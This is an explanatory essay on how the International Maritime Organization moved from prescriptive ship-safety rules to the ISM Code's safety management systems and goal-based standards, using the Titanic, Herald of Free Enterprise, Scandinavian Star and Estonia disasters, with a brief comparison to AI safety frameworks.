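# From prescriptive rules to safety management systems and goal-based standards at the International Maritime Organization

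## How ships are regulated, and three ways to write a safety rule

Governments agree the rules for international shipping at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. For most of IMO's history, those rules specified what shipowners had to build and carry. IMO later added two other kinds of rule. The International Safety Management Code (ISM Code), adopted in 1993 and mandatory from 1998, requires each shipping company to run a safety management system, meaning the policies, procedures, reporting lines and audits through which it manages safety ashore and on board. Goal-based standards, adopted for oil tankers and bulk carriers in 2010, state what a ship's structure must achieve and leave private bodies to write the detailed rules. People still dispute whether such rules made ships safer or mainly produced paperwork. The question now matters for AI too, because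 developers of the most capable systems write their own safety frameworks, and some laws require them to.

### Who makes the rules and who checks them

IMO has no ship inspectors and cannot detain a ship or fine its owner. Its member states negotiate treaties, and each state applies them to the ships on its register. The main safety treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets minimum standards for the construction, equipment and operation of ships. According to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, the flag state (the state that registers a ship) must ensure that the ship complies, and certificates serve as proof.

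Flag states delegate much of this work to recognized organizations, which survey and certify ships. These are usually classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV that write technical rules for ships and survey ships against them. IMO's *Resolution MSC.47(66)* (1996) added a regulation to SOLAS requiring every ship to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a classification society that the flag state recognizes, or national standards of equivalent safety.

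The port state makes the last check. A government may inspect a foreign ship in its port when it has clear grounds to believe that the ship falls substantially short of the convention, and it can hold the ship there until the owner fixes the fault.

Enforcement by the flag state is the weak point in this system, because the owner chooses the flag. A Greek or Japanese company can register its ships in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands without trading there or employing anyone who lives there. Registers earn fees from their ships, so a state that enforces the rules strictly risks losing ships to a laxer one. The flag state may also have little contact with the people who run the ship. Port state control makes up for some of this because it covers ships of any flag, and SOLAS has also required member states to undergo IMO audits since 2016. But a port inspector sees one ship for a short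 time, and the office that manages it may be on another continent.

### The prescriptive tradition

A prescriptive rule states the equipment, dimension or action that it requires. A well-known example that failed is the table issued in 1894 by the Board of Trade, the British department that regulated shipping. It fixed the minimum number and volume of a ship's lifeboats according to its gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry of 1912 reported in *Board of Trade's Administration* that the table stopped at "10,000 and upwards", which was reasonable when the largest emigrant steamer afloat measured 12,952 tons. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons, but the table and a supplementary rule for emigrant ships required her to carry only as much as a 10,000-ton ship, which was 9,625 cubic feet of boats and rafts, enough for 962 people. Her owners had provided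 1,178 places, more than the law required, but 2,201 people were on board when she sank.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, gave the inquiry several reasons for not changing the table. He said the Atlantic passenger trade had an excellent record, ships were getting stronger, and wireless and agreed routes had reduced the danger. More boats would have required more crew, who would have had nothing else to do. Owners were already exceeding the table's requirements voluntarily, and he thought the state should not intervene while they did. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, found "much force" in these reasons but held that they did not excuse eighteen years without a change. The Board had begun a revision in February 1911 and had an advisory committee's report by July, but the old table was still in force when the ship sailed.

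In the inquiry's *Recommendations*, Mersey asked that the number of lifeboat places be based on the number of people on board rather than the ship's tonnage, that crews hold drills at least weekly and record them in the ship's log, and that governments call an international conference. The conference produced the first SOLAS convention in 1914. Marine Review (1914), an American trade magazine, reported the principle of its Article XL, that a ship may never have more people aboard during a voyage than its lifeboats and pontoon rafts can hold. The First World War kept the convention from coming into force, but governments adopted new versions in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974. The 1974 version, amended many times, is still in force.

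Rules in this style are very useful in practice because anyone can check them. SOLAS requires a lifejacket for every person on board and at least 0.35 square metres of clear deck for each person at a muster station, the place where people gather in an emergency. Inspectors in Hamburg and Singapore will get the same answer with a list and a tape measure. This consistency matters a lot when enforcement depends on many governments of uneven quality.

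Prescriptive rules also have clear drawbacks. Governments tend to write them after a disaster, for the ships they already know, and revise them slowly. For example, in 1975 the IMO Assembly approved a change that allowed passenger ships to have watertight doors for vehicles in the bulkheads below the main dividing deck, but the change did not become binding until September 1984 (IMO, 1997). The 1974 convention shortened such delays through tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless enough governments object. IMO used this procedure to replace the whole chapter on life-saving equipment, adopting the new text in June 1996 and bringing it into force in July 1998. Even so, the new chapter applied mainly to ships whose keels were laid from that date onwards. Older ships could follow the older rules until they had equipment replaced or underwent major alterations.

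*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in AI regulation, where specific rules give firms certainty and are easier to enforce, but quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking.

Prescriptive rules had another gap, which a faster procedure would not have closed. They covered the ship and its crew but hardly touched on how the owner ran the company. Mersey came near the subject when he recommended that steamship companies' own regulations should tell captains to slow down at night or change course when ice was reported. SOLAS did not cover company management in general until eighty years later, after a run of serious accidents in the late 1980s that included the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. According to IMO's *Safety management and safety culture*, management faults had contributed to human error in these accidents.

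### Making firms write their own rules

British factory law had met the same difficulty earlier. In July 1972 the government published the report of the Committee on Safety and Health at Work, chaired by Lord Robens (Hansard, 1972). The committee complained that Britain had "too much law of the wrong type". *Reflections on Robens*, a fifty-year retrospective by History of OSH, gives the committee's figures: nine main groups of statutes, nearly 500 subordinate instruments, and an average of five years between the first draft of a regulation and its issue. Robens wanted employers and workers to carry the main responsibility for safety, within a framework that the state would set and enforce. Parliament built the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 on that idea. Under this form of regulated self-regulation, the law requires each firm to work out its own precautions.

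Three decades later, Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, proposed a theory of when this works. They classify rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which the regulator intervenes. Technology-based rules, which the shipping industry calls prescriptive, govern what the firm does. Performance-based rules govern the result. Management-based rules govern planning. They require the firm to identify its hazards, decide how to control them, train its staff, monitor the outcome and correct what goes wrong.

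If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, the regulator can find a good technical solution and prescribe it. If the regulator can measure results cheaply, it can set a target and let firms decide how to meet it. When neither condition holds, requiring firms to plan may be the best option, because they know their own hazards better than any official does. Shipping companies fit this last case fairly well. They range from owners of a single ship to operators of large tanker fleets, and serious accidents are too rare to track any one company's safety. Prescriptive rules still suit lifejackets, however, which helps to explain why IMO added management rules to the prescriptive ones instead of replacing them.

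A firm may know more than its regulator and still be unwilling to act. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice as two decisions, whether to plan and whether to carry out the plan. Planning costs the firm *C*. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff *M*, which may be negative. The firm can only estimate this payoff in advance, as E(*M*). With no regulator, the firm plans if E(*M*) − *C* > 0 and carries out the plan if *M* > 0. If both hold, the state doesn't need to intervene. If planning looks unprofitable but carrying out the plan would be profitable, the regulator only needs to require planning. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals works on this basis, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning. Coglianese and Lazer think the most likely case is that neither step is profitable. The regulator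 then has to enforce both, and the expected penalty for not carrying out the plan must exceed the loss from doing so.

Enforcing only the second step can backfire, as their worked example shows. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a saving of $1 million. E(*M*) is $100,000, and the firm will pay for the study if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a hazard which the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on, E(*M*) drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off without the study.

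Their evidence, from American food and chemical regulation, is encouraging about results but worrying about enforcement. After meat and poultry plants had to adopt hazard plans in the late 1990s, the share of samples with Salmonella fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product, though these before-and-after figures cannot separate the rule's effect from other causes. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Food and Drug Administration inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and on about half of those visits the production line they had picked was idle, so they could only read the paperwork.

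Private auditors can extend a regulator's resources, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that auditors have a reason to be lenient with the clients who pay them, so the regulator must judge the auditor as well as the firm. In shipping, recognized organizations fill this auditing role, and a shipowner can also replace the regulator by registering the ship under another flag.

### Three kinds of rule, and one ship to abandon

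IMO now uses prescriptive rules, management-system rules and goal-based standards side by side. A management-system rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, requires a company to plan, document, check and improve its own handling of risk. Writers on AI often call such rules process-based. A goal-based standard states an objective and the functions that a design must perform, leaves the means to others, and requires someone to verify the solution. IMO's scheme for these standards has five tiers. A goal-based standard resembles a performance-based rule, but the verifier has to judge the design in advance because no one can wait for shipwrecks to measure the result.

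IMO had tried this kind of reasoning long before it used the name. The 1960 SOLAS convention set fixed calculations for spacing a passenger ship's watertight bulkheads. In 1973 the IMO Assembly approved an alternative that IMO describes as probabilistic. For each compartment or group of compartments *i*, the designer estimates the probability *p*ᵢ that damage floods it and the probability *s*ᵢ that the ship then neither capsizes nor sinks. The sum of the products *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ is the attained index *A*, the ship's overall chance of surviving a collision. The designer chooses where to put the bulkheads, and the design passes if *A* is at least equal to a required index *R*, which rises with the ship's length and the number of passengers.

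The term "goal-based standard" is better kept for rules about what a ship or its equipment must achieve. People also apply "goal-based" to the British act of 1974 and sometimes to the ISM Code, which causes some confusion. Both state broad objectives and leave the detail to the firm. But the ISM Code is a management-system rule, because its duties concern what a company must plan, record and audit.

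The rules for abandoning ship show the difference in practice. The prescriptive rule, which dates from 1914, requires a lifeboat place for everyone. An inspector can count the places, examine the boats and test the launching gear. The rule fails when people cannot use the places. In 1887, a House of Commons committee reported that a passenger ship with boats for everyone would lack the crew to man them, and the time to lower them if it sank quickly. Launching is harder still when a ship leans heavily to one side.

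SOLAS prescribes actions as well as equipment. Its 1996 text requires every crew member to take part in an abandon-ship drill each month, and survival craft to be stowed so that two people can prepare them for boarding and launching in less than five minutes. A prescribed action can itself be dangerous. Ships must launch each lifeboat at least every three months, and according to Cruise & Ferry Review (2024), many lifeboat deaths happened during launching, often because of faulty hooks. In 2009 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed that the crew need not normally be aboard while the boat is lowered.

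Under a management-system rule, the company has to work out how to evacuate each of its ships, write the procedure, give each person a task, hold drills, record them and change the procedure when a drill goes badly. The inspector can read the procedure, compare the drill log with the crew list, question sailors about their duties or ask to see a drill. It is much harder to judge whether the procedure would work on that ship in a real emergency. The typical failure is paper compliance, in which the log is complete but the drills were perfunctory or never took place, or the manual describes a different ship.

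A goal-based standard might require that everyone be able to leave the ship within thirty minutes, by boat, raft, slide or any other means that the designer can show to work. SOLAS already allows this kind of flexibility to a limited extent. IMO's *Revised Guidelines on Alternative Design and Arrangements* (2019) set out the engineering analysis that an owner needs in order to depart from the prescribed life-saving arrangements. The main check takes place before the ship enters service, when the verifier reviews the calculations, simulations and trials. Afterwards an inspector can confirm that the ship still matches the approved design, but cannot test the thirty-minute limit in a real sinking. If the trial used fit volunteers in daylight on a level deck, or if the verifier knew less about evacuation than the designer did, an error in the estimated evacuation time may stay hidden until a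 real emergency.

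## The Herald of Free Enterprise and the failure of management ashore, 1987

The Herald of Free Enterprise, a British car ferry, capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on the evening of 6 March 1987 after sailing with her bow doors open. The government appointed a judge, Mr Justice Sheen, to investigate with four assessors. He delivered the court's findings on 24 July, and the Transport Secretary, Paul Channon, summarised them in Parliament the same day. According to Hansard (1987), the court found that the ship's construction met the statutory requirements, that she had a valid passenger ship safety certificate, and that she carried more life-saving equipment than the law required. The Titanic had also complied with the rules of her day. The court even concluded that nobody had committed a statutory offence by taking the Herald to sea with her doors open.

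### How the ship sailed

The Herald was a roll-on/roll-off ship, or ro-ro. Vehicles drove on at one end and off at the other, along a deck that ran the length of the ship with no walls across it. The assistant boatswain was supposed to close the bow doors, but Sheen found that he had fallen asleep in his cabin after finishing his cleaning and maintenance work, and slept through the call to harbour stations. The boatswain, who was the last man on the vehicle deck, left the doors open because he did not regard closing them as part of his duties.

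The chief officer was in charge of loading that deck, and a written instruction from 1984 required the loading officer to make sure the doors were secure. Officers took this to mean checking that someone was at the controls or on the way there. The chief officer was also expected on the bridge before sailing. As the opposition spokesman Peter Snape told the Commons, the ship had one officer fewer than usual, which left the chief officer with two jobs in different places.

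The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no light to show their position. Under the ship's standing orders, heads of department had to report anything that would make the ship unready for sea, and the captain was to assume she was ready if he had heard nothing by sailing time. Lewry heard nothing and assumed the doors were shut, but the man who should have shut them was asleep.

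The Herald left the berth at 18:05 GMT, five minutes late and low at the bow. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach her upper vehicle deck at the highest tides, so the crew had lowered the bow by filling a forward ballast tank. Some of that water was still in the tank when she sailed. The court thought she was probably also overloaded but did not consider this a cause of the accident. At 18:24 she passed the outer harbour wall and picked up speed. The bow wave rose over the sill of the open doors and water poured onto the vehicle deck. About four minutes later she capsized to port and came to rest on her side in shallow water, which kept her from sinking completely.

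Water on an open deck is dangerous because it moves. When the ship leans, the water runs to the lower side and its weight pushes that side down further. Naval architects measure an upright ship's resistance to leaning by its metacentric height, *GM*, which on a ferry is usually a few metres at most. A layer of loose water of length *l* and breadth *b* reduces *GM* by roughly *lb*³/12*V*, where *V* is the volume of water that the ship displaces. On a hypothetical ferry that displaces 8,000 cubic metres, water covering a deck 100 metres long and 20 metres wide would reduce *GM* by more than 8 metres, and the ship could no longer float upright. The formula holds only for small angles, but it shows that the loss grows with the cube of the water's breadth. One wall along the middle of the deck would therefore cut the loss to a quarter. Walls across the deck would also reduce it, by confining the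 water to a shorter length, but they would stop vehicles from driving through, which a ro-ro is designed to allow.

*Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), the British government's page on the investigation, gives the death toll as 193 and adds that the 1987 report listed 188 confirmed deaths. Some academic papers still use the lower figure, but 193 is the better one. Rescuers saved about 350 people.

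### What the court found ashore

The court blamed the master, the chief officer, the assistant boatswain and the company, Townsend Car Ferries, "at all levels of management". It suspended the master's certificate for one year and the chief officer's for two. Sheen said the company suffered from "the disease of sloppiness", his best-known phrase, which IMO's web page *Safety management* quoted years later.

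Townsend's ships had gone to sea with bow or stern doors open on at least five earlier occasions. On one of them, in 1983, the assistant boatswain of a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, had also fallen asleep. Managers knew about some of these incidents but had not told the other masters. Captain Lewry said in evidence that if he had known about them, he would have required a report that the doors were closed before he sailed.

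Masters had also asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. A captain of the Pride suggested them in June 1985, pointing out how short the distance was between the berth and the open sea. Managers ashore circulated the memo and treated it as a joke. One asked whether the bridge needed an indicator to show that the deck storekeeper was "awake and sober". Another remarked that the company already paid someone to close the doors. Masters asked for the lights again in 1986, and managers again refused.

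The company also dealt poorly with complaints that its ferries carried more passengers than permitted, and with the difficulty of reading the ships' draughts (how deep they sat in the water). It pressed crews to leave quickly. In August 1986 the operations manager at Zeebrugge wrote that ships should sail fifteen minutes early and that staff should pressure an officer who was too slow.

The directors disagreed about who was responsible for safety. One accepted that he was, while another told the court that no single director was. Sheen concluded in his report that the board "did not appreciate their responsibility" for managing the ships safely (quoted in Bhattacharya, 2012, *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*).

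How much blame the crew deserved was disputed at once. Snape called the suspensions deplorable because the two officers had followed arrangements that management had condoned or approved. He also accused the Department of Transport of never making unannounced checks on loading or working practices, and of cutting the number of inspectors. Channon rejected much of this criticism but extended the department's ferry checks to include random ones on loading, stability and passenger numbers. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1988) confirmed that British passenger ships were surveyed annually, with random general inspections in between. These checks could detect an overloaded ferry, but an inspector on the quay would not have seen the memo about the lights.

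### Why the manslaughter case failed

Bereaved relatives formed an association that campaigned for safer ro-ro ferries and for making it easier to hold companies to account when their operations killed people (Spooner, 1995). The criminal law soon proved an obstacle to the second aim.

An inquest jury found in 1987 that the victims had been unlawfully killed, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then renamed P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals with manslaughter. The company argued that only a natural person could commit manslaughter. The judge disagreed, and Douglas notes in *Master or Servant* that the case established that a corporation could be convicted of manslaughter under English law.

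The trial collapsed in October 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the judge ruled that there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including Captain Lewry. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant boatswain.

The difficulty was the identification doctrine, which *Corporate Manslaughter* (Marson and Ferris, 2019) describes as a source of many problems in prosecuting companies. Under this doctrine, a company is guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its directing mind is guilty. In 1990 the prosecution therefore had to prove that a senior manager had been reckless about an obvious and serious risk of a ship sailing with open doors. The judge would not let it add together the smaller faults of several people and attribute the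 total to the company. But Sheen had found faults of that kind from the board to the junior superintendents, with nobody clearly in charge of safety, so the doctrine favoured a company that left responsibilities vague.

Townsend might have been easier to convict of a different offence. John Prescott, a Labour MP, told the Commons that regulations made in 1984 already obliged shipping companies to provide safe working practices, and that breaking them was a crime. Channon relied on the court's view that no statutory offence had occurred and promised to create an offence of sailing with open doors. A later rail case suggests that Prescott's approach had some merit. A 2000 judgment in the BAILII case-law database concerns a train operator that escaped conviction for manslaughter after a fatal crash but pleaded guilty under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which followed the Robens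 report. The trial judge fined the operator £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management". The driver was the only employee prosecuted.

The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) proposed an offence based on management failure, and Parliament created the offence of corporate manslaughter in 2007. That offence applies only after someone has died, and regulators in 1987 also needed a way to act against a company like Townsend before it lost a ship.

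### Lights, locks and stability

The quickest response was to require more equipment. On the day of Sheen's report, Channon announced that he would require every ro-ro passenger ship using British ports, whatever its flag, to have lights showing the position of the doors, television cameras covering the vehicle deck, and self-contained emergency lighting. Britain then took its proposals to IMO, whose Maritime Safety Committee amended SOLAS in April 1988 to require door indicators on the bridge, a means of detecting leaks through the doors, and patrols or cameras on vehicle decks. The committee also required emergency lighting that would work for three hours at any angle of heel. As IMO recorded in 1997, these rules took effect in October 1989, eighteen months after adoption. The committee had never before used tacit acceptance to bring in an amendment in less than two years.

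Britain requested and paid for a special session that October. The session adopted a second package of rules, which took effect in April 1990. Crews had to lock the loading doors before a voyage and keep them closed until the next berth, and the master had to work out the ship's trim and stability before leaving. New passenger ships had to meet a stricter stability standard, SOLAS 90, which required that a ship flooded after hull damage lean no more than 15 degrees before the crew corrected it.

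Of all these measures, the indicator light would most clearly have prevented the accident. Captain Lewry was awake on the bridge and had nearly twenty minutes between the berth and the outer wall to notice it. He only had to keep the speed down until someone closed the doors. The locking rule would have helped less by itself, because he already believed the doors were closed. A proper check of trim might have revealed how low the bow was, though the ship would still have been open to the sea. The stability standard would probably have done little, because it dealt with damage to the hull and, as a panel of IMO experts later pointed out, did not account for water building up on the vehicle deck.

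The hazard had been known for decades. In 1953 heavy seas broke the stern door of the ferry Princess Victoria, and 133 people died. In 1977 an IMO sub-committee discussed how loose water on an undivided deck could destabilise a ship, yet decided that ro-ros needed no special stability rules. It later drafted a method for assessing the stability of dry cargo ships, including cargo ro-ros, and asked governments to try it. Their replies were still arriving when the Herald capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. Prescriptive rules changed very quickly after that, but only in response to those deaths.

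SOLAS 90 applied only to new ships, and cost slowed its extension to existing ones. Britain proposed the extension in 1992. Converting the country's own ferries would cost an average of £650,000 a ship, according to British estimates. Most governments thought the standard too high for old ships and adopted a weaker version, phased in over eleven years from October 1994. Only Britain and Ireland held out for the full standard. A 1993 agreement applied it to existing ferries on most routes between Britain and the Continent.

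### An idea older than the accident

The second regulatory response was to make companies manage safety properly, which the shipping industry had already been advised to do. Bhattacharya traces the idea to the early 1980s, when investigators of tanker casualties found poor safety management and urged managers to give captains more support. The International Chamber of Shipping and the International Shipping Federation then published a voluntary *Code of Good Management Practice in Safe Ship Operation*. In 1986 the British Department of Transport issued Merchant Shipping Notice M.1188, *Good Ship Management*, for British-registered ships. It recommended that each company name a person ashore to monitor the safety of its ships and see that they got the support they needed.

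In Bhattacharya's account, regulators turned to self-regulation by companies because so many owners had moved their ships to laxer flags. This plausibly explains why an international code appealed to governments, but it does not explain the Herald disaster. The ship flew the British flag, and its managers worked in Britain, which had issued M.1188.

The notice was available before the accident, but it was only advice, and Sheen still found no clear responsibility for safety on Townsend's board. The case shows that advice can have little effect. Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a firm that expects no benefit from planning will not plan unless required to, helps to explain why. IMO took up the subject after the accident, first with guidelines in 1989 and then with the ISM Code.

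Captain Lewry's evidence is the best reason to think that a compulsory management system would have saved the Herald. A company that had to record its failures and pass them on to its masters would have told him about the earlier sailings with open doors, and he said that he would then have changed the procedure. It would also have had to give a serious answer to the request for lights.

It is less certain that Townsend would have run the system that way. The managers who laughed at the memo would have written the procedures. The company already had standing orders and a written instruction about the doors, so an auditor who checked only for documents might well have been satisfied. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to ask how the captain knew the doors were shut, or watch the ship leave. A light would have protected better against this particular accident, but it would have done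 nothing about the excess passengers or the unread draughts. Captains had been asking for a light for nearly two years. The case for management rules rests on that delay, because a company that listened to its captains would have fitted the lights without waiting for a law.

### The Estonia and the limits of management

On 28 September 1994 the ro-ro passenger ferry Estonia sank in a storm in the northern Baltic, killing 852 people. IMO's 1997 paper gave an early figure of more than 900. Heavy seas tore off the outer bow door, water flooded the car deck, and the ship rolled over so fast that most passengers, asleep in the early morning, had almost no chance of getting out. IMO had adopted the ISM Code the year before, but it was not yet mandatory, so the loss did not test the Code, though it does show the kind of failure that management rules cannot prevent.

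The Estonia's crew had closed the door, but investigators from Estonia, Finland and Sweden concluded in 1997 that its locks were too weak for the forces the sea could put on them. A safety management system can make sure that the crew closes a door, inspects the locks and reports visible damage, but it cannot make the locks stronger than they were designed to be. A shipping company would not normally recalculate the strength of a ship that had been in service for fourteen years with valid certificates.

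Better management might still have made the sinking less likely. Afterwards, IMO's Secretary-General, William O'Neil, called for a review of ferry safety that would cover, among other subjects, guidance on operating in bad weather and the reporting of safety incidents to the authorities. A captain with clear limits for heavy seas might have slowed down earlier, and reports of door damage on other ferries might have prompted a closer look at the locks. But those measures would only have reduced the strain on a weak door or helped someone discover the weakness.

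The most important remedies concerned the ship's structure. A weaker stability standard for existing ships was due to take effect on 1 October 1994, three days after the Estonia sank, but it is doubtful that even the full SOLAS 90 standard would have helped. British research had found that standard adequate in waves of up to about 1.5 metres, and the Estonia sank in a severe storm. IMO's panel of experts called water on the vehicle deck the "most dangerous problem for a ro-ro ship" and proposed that ferries be able to survive it. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee also agreed that every bow door should have a second door behind it.

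Because the panel had little time and had been told to consider even unlikely accidents if their consequences would be unacceptable, it did no cost-benefit analysis. It knew its proposals might force some ships out of service. Governments disagreed sharply over the water-on-deck rule, and the November 1995 conference did not impose it worldwide. Several northern European states adopted it among themselves in Stockholm the following year, requiring ferries on their routes to survive hull damage with up to half a metre of water on the vehicle deck.

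## The ISM Code: how it was agreed, what it requires and how it is checked

IMO took more than six years after the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized to adopt a code on company management, and almost five more to make it binding on any ship. The rule on door lights had taken two and a half years. Governments were used to agreeing on what a ship must carry, and some doubted that a treaty about ships could cover how an owner ran its office.

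### From a British proposal to a binding code

*Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation* (Sharma, 2025) reconstructs the negotiation of the ISM Code from IMO's records of 1987 to 1994. Britain's first proposals, in July 1987, were purely technical. The IMO Assembly widened the subject in November, when it named human error as the main cause of accidents at sea. It asked the Maritime Safety Committee for guidelines on managing ro-ro passenger ferries, both on board and ashore.

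In December Britain proposed a new SOLAS chapter on the role of management ashore. Each company would name a person ashore to monitor the safety of its ships, and each ship would carry an operating manual. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to extend the idea from ferries to all ships. The Netherlands thought the industry should draft the guidelines for the manual. Shipowners were less enthusiastic. INTERTANKO, the association of independent tanker owners, questioned the need for any new rules, and the International Chamber of Shipping and the International Shipping Federation found IMO's draft guidelines too detailed.

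In October 1988 a working group chaired by Sweden rejected the idea of a designated person, although Sweden supported it. Most members felt shipping companies differed so much that each should choose its own arrangements. The Maritime Safety Committee called the proposed SOLAS chapter premature. Britain put the designated person and the manual into its own law that year and kept objecting at IMO, with support from Canada and an international trade union confederation. In April 1989 the committee again decided against any mention of a named person.

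The Assembly adopted the guidelines on 19 October 1989 as resolution A.647(16), "in a recommendatory form only" (IMO, 1989). They advised companies to have a safety policy, appoint competent masters, investigate accidents and plan drills, but nobody outside the company would check whether it did so. They were also less demanding than Britain's 1986 notice to its shipowners, which had included appointing a named person ashore.

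Six months later, on 7 April 1990, a fire on the Scandinavian Star killed 159 people. The Bahamas-registered ferry was sailing from Oslo to Frederikshavn in Denmark. A new operator had put her on the route about a week earlier with a crew who hardly knew the ship. Norway told the Maritime Safety Committee in May that the 1989 guidelines needed to become mandatory. The official inquiry, whose recommendations reached IMO a year later, agreed and added that flag states should verify compliance. Its report quoted British officials who felt that other countries had treated the lessons of the Herald as "only applicable to the UK".

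The Nordic countries turned these recommendations into proposals in May 1991. They drafted a SOLAS chapter that for the first time provided for outside verification of a company's system. They also rewrote the guidelines with material from ISO 9000, a family of quality-management standards that many shipping companies were already adopting. The new material added internal audits, management reviews and independent assessment. Japan had written a voluntary code for its own passenger ship operators that included a "safe operation manager" ashore, and it now backed Britain on the designated person.

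As a stopgap, the Assembly adopted revised but still advisory guidelines on 6 November 1991 as resolution A.680(17) (IMO, 1991). They included the designated person and suggested subjects for the ship's written instructions. Among these were three that Townsend had been careless about: checking passenger numbers, recording draughts and securing all openings in the hull.

Sharma concludes that the Scandinavian Star did more than the Herald to shape the rules. The order of events supports this for two features, making the rules mandatory and having outsiders check compliance, which had little support before the Scandinavian Star fire and a good deal after it. But the designated person and the operating manual were British proposals that followed the Herald, and the spread of ISO 9000 would probably have pushed IMO towards audits even without the fire. Still, a second disaster, on a ship with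 a different flag and different managers, made it much harder to regard the first as a British problem.

The remaining objections were legal. In April 1992 Japan and Greece, with some support, argued that the new rules did not belong in SOLAS because it dealt with ships, not private companies. Greece also doubted that a flag state could certify a company that did no business there. This objection was serious because many owners have no office in their flag state. In December the committee agreed that the Code would be voluntary at first and become mandatory in stages. The working group then decided to make it mandatory through a new chapter IX of SOLAS.

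The Assembly adopted the Code on 4 November 1993 as resolution A.741(18). IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (1993) urged governments to apply the Code nationally by June 1998, beginning with passenger ships, tankers, gas carriers, bulk carriers and mobile offshore units. Denmark, which had chaired the drafting group, then submitted the text of chapter IX directly to a SOLAS conference in May 1994, unusually without a discussion in the Maritime Safety Committee. Only 11 of the 23 countries in the group had sent comments, mostly about dates and ship types. The conference adopted the chapter after Germany warned that the Code would lose much of its benefit unless qualified bodies did the certifying.

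The EU (1995) made safety management a condition for running regular ro-ro ferry services from its ports, ahead of the worldwide deadline. Elsewhere the Code became mandatory in two stages, according to IMO's *Guidelines on Implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code by Administrations* (2023). From 1 July 1998 it applied to companies operating passenger ships, oil and chemical tankers, gas carriers, bulk carriers and high-speed craft. From 1 July 2002 it also applied to companies operating mobile offshore drilling units and "other cargo ships" of 500 gross tons and upwards. This second group included container ships and general cargo ships, so a large part of the world fleet had more than eight years' notice.

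### What a company must do

The consolidated text, IMO's *ISM Code* (2018), has sixteen sections, of which twelve set out the company's duties and four deal with certificates. Nearly every sentence uses "should", but chapter IX of SOLAS makes the requirements mandatory. They apply to "the Company", meaning the shipowner or whoever has taken over responsibility for operating the ship, such as a professional manager.

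The objectives in Section 1 of the Code are to ensure safety at sea, prevent injury and death, and avoid damage to the environment and property. A company must provide safe working practices, assess the risks it has identified and keep improving its staff's skills. Its system must ensure compliance with mandatory rules and take account of guidelines from IMO, flag states, classification societies and industry bodies. The Code sets no maximum accident rate or acceptable level of risk. Section 2 requires the company to have a written policy on how it will meet the objectives, which could consist only of general promises, and to ensure that staff ashore and on board carry it out.

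Under section 3, the company must define in writing the responsibility and authority of everyone whose work affects safety, and how they relate to one another. Townsend's directors would have had to decide which of them was responsible for safety, though the Code does not prescribe whom they should choose.

Section 4 requires each company to appoint a designated person ashore, a role Britain had sought since 1987. This person must have direct access to the highest level of management, whereas the 1991 guidelines had recommended access only to "senior management". The designated person must also monitor the safety of each ship and ensure that it gets adequate resources and support from the shore. But the Code gives them no power to stop a ship or approve spending, and does not specify their rank. A company can therefore appoint a junior employee who has direct access to the managing director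 but whose concerns the director may ignore.

Section 5 requires the company to state in its safety management system that the master has "overriding authority" to make decisions about safety and pollution, so a master may refuse to sail in bad weather even if the ship will miss its schedule. The Code does not protect a master who is dismissed for doing so. Its preamble only recalls an earlier resolution, A.443(XI), in which the Assembly invited governments to protect masters from unjustifiable dismissal for using their professional judgement.

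Section 6 requires a qualified master who knows the company's system, a qualified and medically fit crew, and any training the company finds necessary. New crew members must become familiar with their duties, and the company must identify the instructions they need before sailing and provide these in writing. Everyone must receive information in a language they understand. These duties correspond fairly closely to what went wrong on the Scandinavian Star. The company still decides how much familiarization is enough, and the easiest way to prove that it took place is a form signed by the sailor.

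Section 7 requires procedures, plans and instructions, with checklists where appropriate, for "key shipboard operations". The company decides which operations are key. The Code omits the 1991 list of suggested subjects, so it does not mention closing a ship's doors. For emergencies, section 8 requires the company to identify what might happen, write procedures, run a programme of drills and be able to respond from the shore at any time. It sets no standard for how realistic a drill must be, though the drill intervals elsewhere in SOLAS still apply.

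Section 9 is meant to let the company learn from accidents, hazardous situations and non-conformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement. Crews must report these events, and the company must investigate and analyse the reports and take corrective action, including measures to prevent a recurrence. The Code does not specify how serious an event must be before crews have to report it. It also does not protect the person who reports an event from blame, or require one company to warn another.

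Section 10, on maintenance, requires the company to inspect its ships at suitable intervals, correct faults and keep records. The company must also identify equipment whose sudden failure could be dangerous and take measures to make it more reliable. The company draws up the list of this equipment itself, so crews may give no special attention to a dangerous item it has left out.

Section 11 requires the company to ensure that valid documents are available wherever people need them, that authorized staff approve changes, and that obsolete copies are removed promptly. The company may keep the documents in whatever form it considers most effective, and their length can vary widely.

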